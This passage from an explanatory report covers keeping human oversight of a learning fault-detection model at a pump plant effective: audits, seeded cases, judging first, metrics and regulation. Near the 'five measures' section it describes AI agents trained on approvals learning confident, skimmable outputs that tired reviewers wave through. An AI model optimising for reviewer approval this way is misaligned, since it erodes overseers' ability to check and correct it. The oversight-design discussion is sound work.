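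One obstacle is that faults are rare. Suppose the pump plant wants to know whether its technicians' unaided detection has risen from 70% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual significance level, it would need about 290 faults before the change and 290 after. The plant has 100 bearing faults a year, so the trial would take almost six years even if technicians judged every fault with the model off. Recordings from inspected bearings would provide enough cases much sooner, but would test only the part of the job that a recording can capture.

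The model also changes slowly. Te'eni and colleagues followed eight cycles of learning, but a plant that releases a new version every six months would need four years for eight updates. If a regulator or an internal safety committee has to approve each version, the wait could be longer. During that time the plant may change its pumps or liquids, and the researchers would have to separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the loop.

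Staff turnover makes the problem worse. If 15% of technicians leave each year, about half of the original group will remain after four years (0.85⁴ is 52%). Those who stay may be the ones who were most skilled at the start, or who liked the model best. Comparing the average score of the first year's staff with that of the fourth year's would mix the effects of learning with those of hiring, so researchers have to follow individuals. A plant that started with four technicians would have about two left to follow after four years.

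A trial also needs a comparison group, since people improve with ordinary practice. Technicians who work with a retrained model should do better than similar technicians whose model stays frozen, and ideally a third group would work without a model. Few plants have enough staff for this. Several plants could pool their staff, but their records may reveal weaknesses in the equipment, past safety failures or details covered by a supplier's contract. Companies have good reasons to keep these records confidential. When they do, other researchers can't check the labels or repeat the analysis.

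## Designing and monitoring the loop

A plant that can't run a six-year trial can still build measurement into its daily work. Operators can judge a case before they see the model's output, and auditors can examine random cases without seeing that output. Engineers can insert test cases with known answers. Crews can sometimes work without the model, and refresher practice can maintain skills they rarely use. All of these measures take time away from production, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

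### Judging before seeing the flag

If the technician records her own diagnosis before the screen shows the model's, the engineers get an independent label. This order should also reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In three "cognitive forcing" designs, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

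| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing designs recovered a little under half of the right answers that people lost to wrong advice, but they did not improve accuracy overall. The designs did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a short delay. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

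Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the idea on 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight made provisional diagnoses before seeing them. The radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image, so judging first took no extra time.

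But the eight radiologists who judged first largely ignored the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or 5% of those where they disagreed with the AI. The AI was right on 94% of findings and they were right on 90%, so they probably passed up some useful corrections. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, although with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

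The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* behaved differently. Their final estimates lay about halfway between their own independent estimates and the AI's, whether or not the AI's were better. Perhaps people find it easier to shift a number than to reverse a diagnosis. Judging first does not determine how much an operator defers afterwards. Its more dependable benefit is the independent first answer, which the plant should store separately from the final one.

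The procedure fails if the technician enters a careless first answer just to see the model's flag. Engineers can detect this by comparing her first answers with what fitters find when they open the bearings. Having her judge first is also wrong for urgent cases. If the model flags a pump that carries hot solvent, the warning should appear immediately.

### Blind audits

Random audits show how many faults the model misses, but only if the auditors judge fairly. A fitter who sees "audit, not flagged" on a work order will expect a sound bearing and can easily overlook early pitting. The plant can avoid this by putting flagged pumps and randomly chosen unflagged ones on a single list, in random order, with nothing to tell them apart.

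Even a little information about the AI's output can spoil the arrangement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German study that compared readings made with and without AI-supported software. The radiologists' worklist showed which examinations the AI had tagged "normal". Some radiologists read all of those with the AI software, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because it made joint discussions of doubtful cases easier. The group read without AI was therefore not independent of it, though nobody intended to distort the study. At the pump plant, even a list sorted by the model's score would reveal too much about the model's output.

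*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that designers of oversight should first ask what reference information a judgement needs and whether the system's own record can supply it. The plant's record can't supply it for missed faults, so the audits are worth the considerable time they take. Auditing a tenth of the unflagged pump-weeks in a 12.5-week quarter means about 240 examinations. If each takes two hours, the total is about 480 hours, nearly one person's full working time for the quarter.

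Audits also fail when crews quietly swap an awkward pump for one that is easier to reach. The sample is then no longer random, and the awkward pumps may be the ones with undetected faults. The plant should record every pump that crews skip and audit it later.

### Seeded test cases

Airport security has a similar problem with rare targets. A screener may examine bags for years without seeing a real bomb, so she gets little practice and almost no feedback. With threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a realistic image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes how the machine shows a message when the screener detects the image, misses it, or reports a threat when the machine has added none.

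The pump plant could mix recordings of failing bearings that fitters later opened into the live readings that technicians review on screen. Some of these recordings should carry a correct flag and others no flag, and the plant should add some recordings of sound bearings with a false flag. A technician would then learn whether she was right within a minute instead of weeks later. The plant could also measure how often she rejects wrong advice without waiting for the model to make enough real mistakes.

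Hofer and Schwaninger recommend combining many results before assessing an individual. If a technician finds 7 of 10 seeded faults, the 95% interval for her true rate runs from about 35% to 93%. If she finds 70 of 100, it runs from 60% to 79%. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues also examine threat image projection as a way to measure screeners' performance. A plant should not assume that measuring people well will also improve their performance.

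Seeding has its own dangers. A seeded reading must never hide a live one, and the system must identify it as seeded before anyone shuts down a healthy pump. Engineers have to keep seeds out of the maintenance record and the training data. Technicians may also learn to recognise old recordings by their sound quality, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding faults. Like defects on a test rig, seeds also contain only known faults.

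### Scheduled work without the model

Seeds test fault-finding at a screen, but technicians also have to decide which pumps to visit and what to listen for. They can practise this only by doing the job without the model. The plant could switch off the display for one crew or one group of pumps, one week in five. The model would keep running in the background, and at the end of each shift the crew would compare its flags with their own list so that they could correct their mistakes.

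The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. At the Japanese hospital where doctors alternated between rooms with and without AI, unaided detection did not decline, but nobody there compared alternating with constant use.

Working without the model leads to fewer missed faults if the plant starts the practice before skills decline. In the earlier example, the technician found 75% of faults alone and 78.5% with the model. Working without it for a fifth of the year would lower her detection rate for the year by 0.7 percentage points, or less than one of the plant's 100 annual faults. If her unaided rate fell while the model improved, each week without it would lower the rate much more. A plant that waits until skills have visibly declined will therefore find the remedy harder to justify. It will also be tempted to schedule the weeks without the model for quiet periods, when the technician would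 miss few faults but get almost no practice.

### Refresher practice

Even without a model, some tasks come up too rarely for operators to maintain their skills through ordinary work. Kluge and Frank's *Counteracting skill decay* (2014) studied one of these, the start-up procedure of a simulated process plant, in two experiments with 68 people each. In the first, one group practised the procedure again and another had to show they could still do it. Both refreshers helped people retain the skill, but the demonstration imposed a higher mental workload. In the second, one group rehearsed the steps mentally and another took a test on them. Both helped people retain their knowledge of the procedure.

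A short written test may help a technician remember the order of the valves for shutting down a leaking solvent pump, but if she also has to operate them, the experiments better support hands-on practice. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), describing a review of the research, reports that even minor refreshers have an effect and that feedback during initial training helps people retain complex skills.

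*What should I do now?* reports two training studies from the chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee chemical technicians refreshed emergency skills in virtual reality. In the other, 45 people practised teamwork skills in three short sessions on the job. Participants rated both well, and the results suggested that such training could counteract skill decay. The paper adds that refreshers are well established in aviation and shipping, while the chemical industry has no comparable standard.

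Refreshers can also waste time on skills that people still have. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, a preliminary study of five military controllers by ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, makes this point and proposes fitting retraining to each person's rate of decay. A plant could similarly test people first and retrain them only where their scores have dropped. None of these studies covers detecting faint faults by ear or eye, so how often technicians should practise this is still a guess.

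### Keeping independent labels apart

The safeguards produce labels that vary widely in value, and mixing them in one table would lose much of the benefit. Each entry should record why someone examined the pump, whether that person had seen the model's output, which model version was running, and how they determined the label. For audited pumps, it should also record the probability that the pump was selected.

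| Label | Use in training | Use in deciding on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Flag confirmed or dismissed on screen | Low weight, or none | None |
| Technician's diagnosis before seeing the flag | Yes, weighted by tested skill | None, but useful for assessing her |
| Bearing opened because of a flag | Yes | Precision |
| Bearing opened in a random audit | Only after its use in testing ends | Recall and precision |

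Opening a bearing reliably shows whether it is faulty, but if someone opened it because of a flag, the model's output still determined which case was checked. Suppose the plant has four years of records from one version of the model. Fitters confirmed 280 flagged faults, and audits of a tenth of the unflagged pump-weeks found 12 more, which scales up to 120 across all unflagged pump-weeks. This version's recall is therefore 280 out of 400, or 70%. Engineers now run a new version on the stored readings, and it flags 270 of the 280 faults and 5 of the 12.

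With the audits included, the new version's recall is (270 + 50) / 400, or 80%. On the flagged faults alone, it looks worse than the old one, because it finds 96% of them and the old one by definition found 100%. The engineers would have rejected a better model if they had relied on labels the old one had selected. The recall estimate is rough, since it depends on five audited faults, but finding any two of the 12 would have put the new version ahead.

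The audited cases can play this role only while engineers keep them out of training. The model then can't learn from these cases, which contain the faults that would improve it most. Engineers could compromise by moving the oldest audited cases into the training data each year as new ones replace them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes what can happen without such a separation when AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and ask a person to approve some of the steps. A tired person approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers count approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful checking even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues would allow approvals into training only if someone audits them against independent measures of how well people are checking. The pump model writes no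 summaries, but it can learn in the same way to produce flags that technicians habitually confirm.

### Five measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Recall from audits | flagged faults / (flagged faults + Σ yᵢ / πᵢ) |
| Unaided detection rate | faults found with the model off / all faults in the test |
| Wrong advice rejected | wrong outputs that the operator overrode / all wrong outputs |
| Overrides that proved right | right overrides / overrides with a known outcome |
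| Time to known outcome | median of (date of outcome − date of judgement) |

The sum in the first formula is the estimate of missed faults explained earlier. The plant should report a false-alarm rate with the unaided rate, because a technician who calls every bearing faulty will detect 100% of faults. It should also calculate the rejection rate separately for false flags and missing flags.

When calculating the last measure, the plant should count open cases as still waiting. If half of the outcomes arrive after 10 days and the other half have not arrived after 60, the median of the known outcomes is 10 days, which looks excellent. Including the open cases puts the median at the boundary between the two halves and reveals the backlog.

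The number of overrides and the agreement rate are easier to collect, but neither can distinguish a better model from a less careful operator. In the next table, a technician starts with a model that is wrong on 20 of 100 cases. The table compares what happens if only the model improves with what happens if the only change is that she checks less.

| | At the start | Better model | Less careful technician |
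|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Errors she rejects | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Right answers she wrongly rejects | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Overrides | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Agreement with the model | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Overrides that proved right | 80% | 44% | 67% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Final answers that are right | 92 | 94 | 83 |

Overrides and agreement are the same in both futures. The share of overrides that proved right is even higher in the future where she has become less careful, because in the other future a better model leaves her fewer errors to correct. Only the rejection rate shows that she is less careful.

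The rejection rate can also mislead if nobody checks the final result. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But final accuracy was lower with the AI, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because its first opinions included more false alarms.

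Mitchell and colleagues suggest some warning signs that need no ground truth, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. They also acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. People work towards a measure once their pay depends on it, so technicians rewarded for overrides would produce more of them. A plant will get more honest first diagnoses if it uses individual results only to decide who needs practice.

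### One quarter at the pump plant

The plant releases the new version, which has an estimated recall of 80%, at the start of a quarter. Over the next 12.5 weeks, the model flags 75 of 2,500 pump-weeks. The technicians receive the flagged pumps mixed with about 240 unflagged ones, included as an audit, and record a diagnosis for each before they see the model's output. Fitters then open every bearing on the list, whatever the diagnosis. They find faults in 20 of the flagged cases and none of the unflagged ones.

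The clean audit is weak evidence by itself, because an audit of this size would find no missed faults about 12% of the time even if the new version had missed 20. The engineers add the results to the stored audits and leave the recall estimate at about 80%.

Meanwhile, each of the four technicians judges 50 recordings with the model off, 25 of them from failing bearings. The engineers also add 40 failing bearings without a flag to the technicians' ordinary screen work.

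| | Previous quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Model's recall, from stored audits | 70% | 80% |
| Unaided detection | 75 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| False alarms with the model off | 10 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
| False flags rejected | 46 of 58 (79%) | 44 of 55 (80%) |
| Seeded faults found without a flag | 16 of 40 (40%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Overrides of flags that proved right | 46 of 47 (98%) | 44 of 45 (98%) |
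| Median time to known outcome | 12 days | 30 days |

The model has improved, but the technicians have become worse at finding faults without it. The size of the drop in unaided detection is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 28 points. The technicians' false alarms have hardly changed, so it is unlikely that they have just become more reluctant to report faults. The problem doesn't show in their overrides, because most of the model's flags are false and dismissing one is usually right.

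Production figures would not show it either. If technicians still find 95% of the faults that the model flags, the team now finds 81% of all faults (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 25), up from 78.5%. But the team also depends more on the model. If drift later lowered the model's recall to 60%, the team would find 67% of faults, compared with 73% had it kept its earlier skill.

The plant should keep the new version, because the weaker technicians would find only 74% with the old one. It should postpone any plan to cut inspection rounds or other protection, especially on solvent pumps. For the next round of training, the engineers should use opened bearings and leave out diagnoses made by ear.

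Next, the plant has to find the cause. It should break the results down by technician and type of pump, to tell lost skill from skill that a newcomer never had. It should also check how long technicians wait to hear what was wrong with a pump. If a workshop backlog makes them wait a month, they learn less from each case, and clearing the backlog may help more than a training course.

Everyone should then practise on recordings of the faults they missed, with immediate answers, and work without the model one week in five. If they worked without it on every pump, they would now miss about four more faults a year (0.2 × (81 − 60)), so the plant should restrict those weeks to cooling-water pumps. After a quarter, it should retest everyone on recordings they have not heard before. Until then, it should release a new version of the model only to fix a dangerous error. If the scores stay low, the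 managers have to stop counting on the technicians as a backup and pay for another backup.

### Duties on oversight and competence

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the company that uses it. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, in proportion to its risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing it must be able to interpret its output, override it and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work. For the pump plant, these duties would apply only if the model counts as high-risk, and they would begin on the postponed dates given earlier.

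*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the person overseeing a system to be able to override it, so having someone present is not enough. A regulator can't easily verify that ability. The paper cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. All of them were free to disagree with the AI, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made when using it. A plant that knows what share of wrong advice its technicians reject has better evidence of effective oversight than one that can only point to an override button. The Act sets no minimum for that share and does not require anyone to test operators with the system off.

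Aviation has dealt with the question for longer. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft from trouble. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in ordinary service, for example when workload is low, and to cover manual flying in training. The alert is advisory, but airline pilots must also pass regular simulator checks.

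The most relevant official guidance for plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, and may overlook safety problems that the AI misses. It recommends training people to check the AI's output against other sources, including vibration sensors, temperature sensors and their own senses. It also recommends that plants write procedures for when the output is wrong, set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur.

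CISA states that all of this is voluntary. The guidance includes a fictional example similar to the pump plant, in which an AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example's targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness. A plant could meet all three while its technicians became much worse at working without the AI, so anyone who copies the example should also measure that skill.

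### How much oversight is worth

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should give the needs of the people overseeing AI as much weight as the AI's capability, because the irony that Bainbridge described extends to AI agents. They recommend using several safeguards together, and note that audits, planted errors and rotation keep working even when an operator's own judgement has declined. Having the operator make her own judgement first is less dependable, because it requires her effort each time.

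That position paper reports no trial of the whole package, and much of its evidence comes from writing and programming. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that research on people working with AI is typically done in short laboratory studies, which can't show whether a safeguard still works after a year of routine.

The main objection is that people cannot check everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action of an agent that works through long chains of steps. It recommends matching human decisions to the risk and reversibility of each action, and requiring less approval as the agent proves reliable. At the pump plant, people can easily examine 75 flags a quarter, but not all 2,425 unflagged pump-weeks. Relaxing checks is also riskier in a learning loop, because those checks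 supply the evidence that the model is reliable.

Of the plant's safeguards, the unaided tests and seeded cases take the least time, about 20 hours a quarter at five minutes a recording. Opening the flagged bearings takes 150 hours, and the audits take 480. No plant has a good reason to skip the tests and seeded cases, which provide its only direct evidence of what its technicians can do alone. The full set of audits is harder to justify. A plant could reasonably cut them on cooling-water pumps and keep them on solvent pumps, though its estimate of recall would be less precise.

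In a learning loop, equal priority for operators and the model should mean that a fall in operators' unaided skill can delay a release, just as a fall in the model's recall can. It therefore need not mean equal spending.
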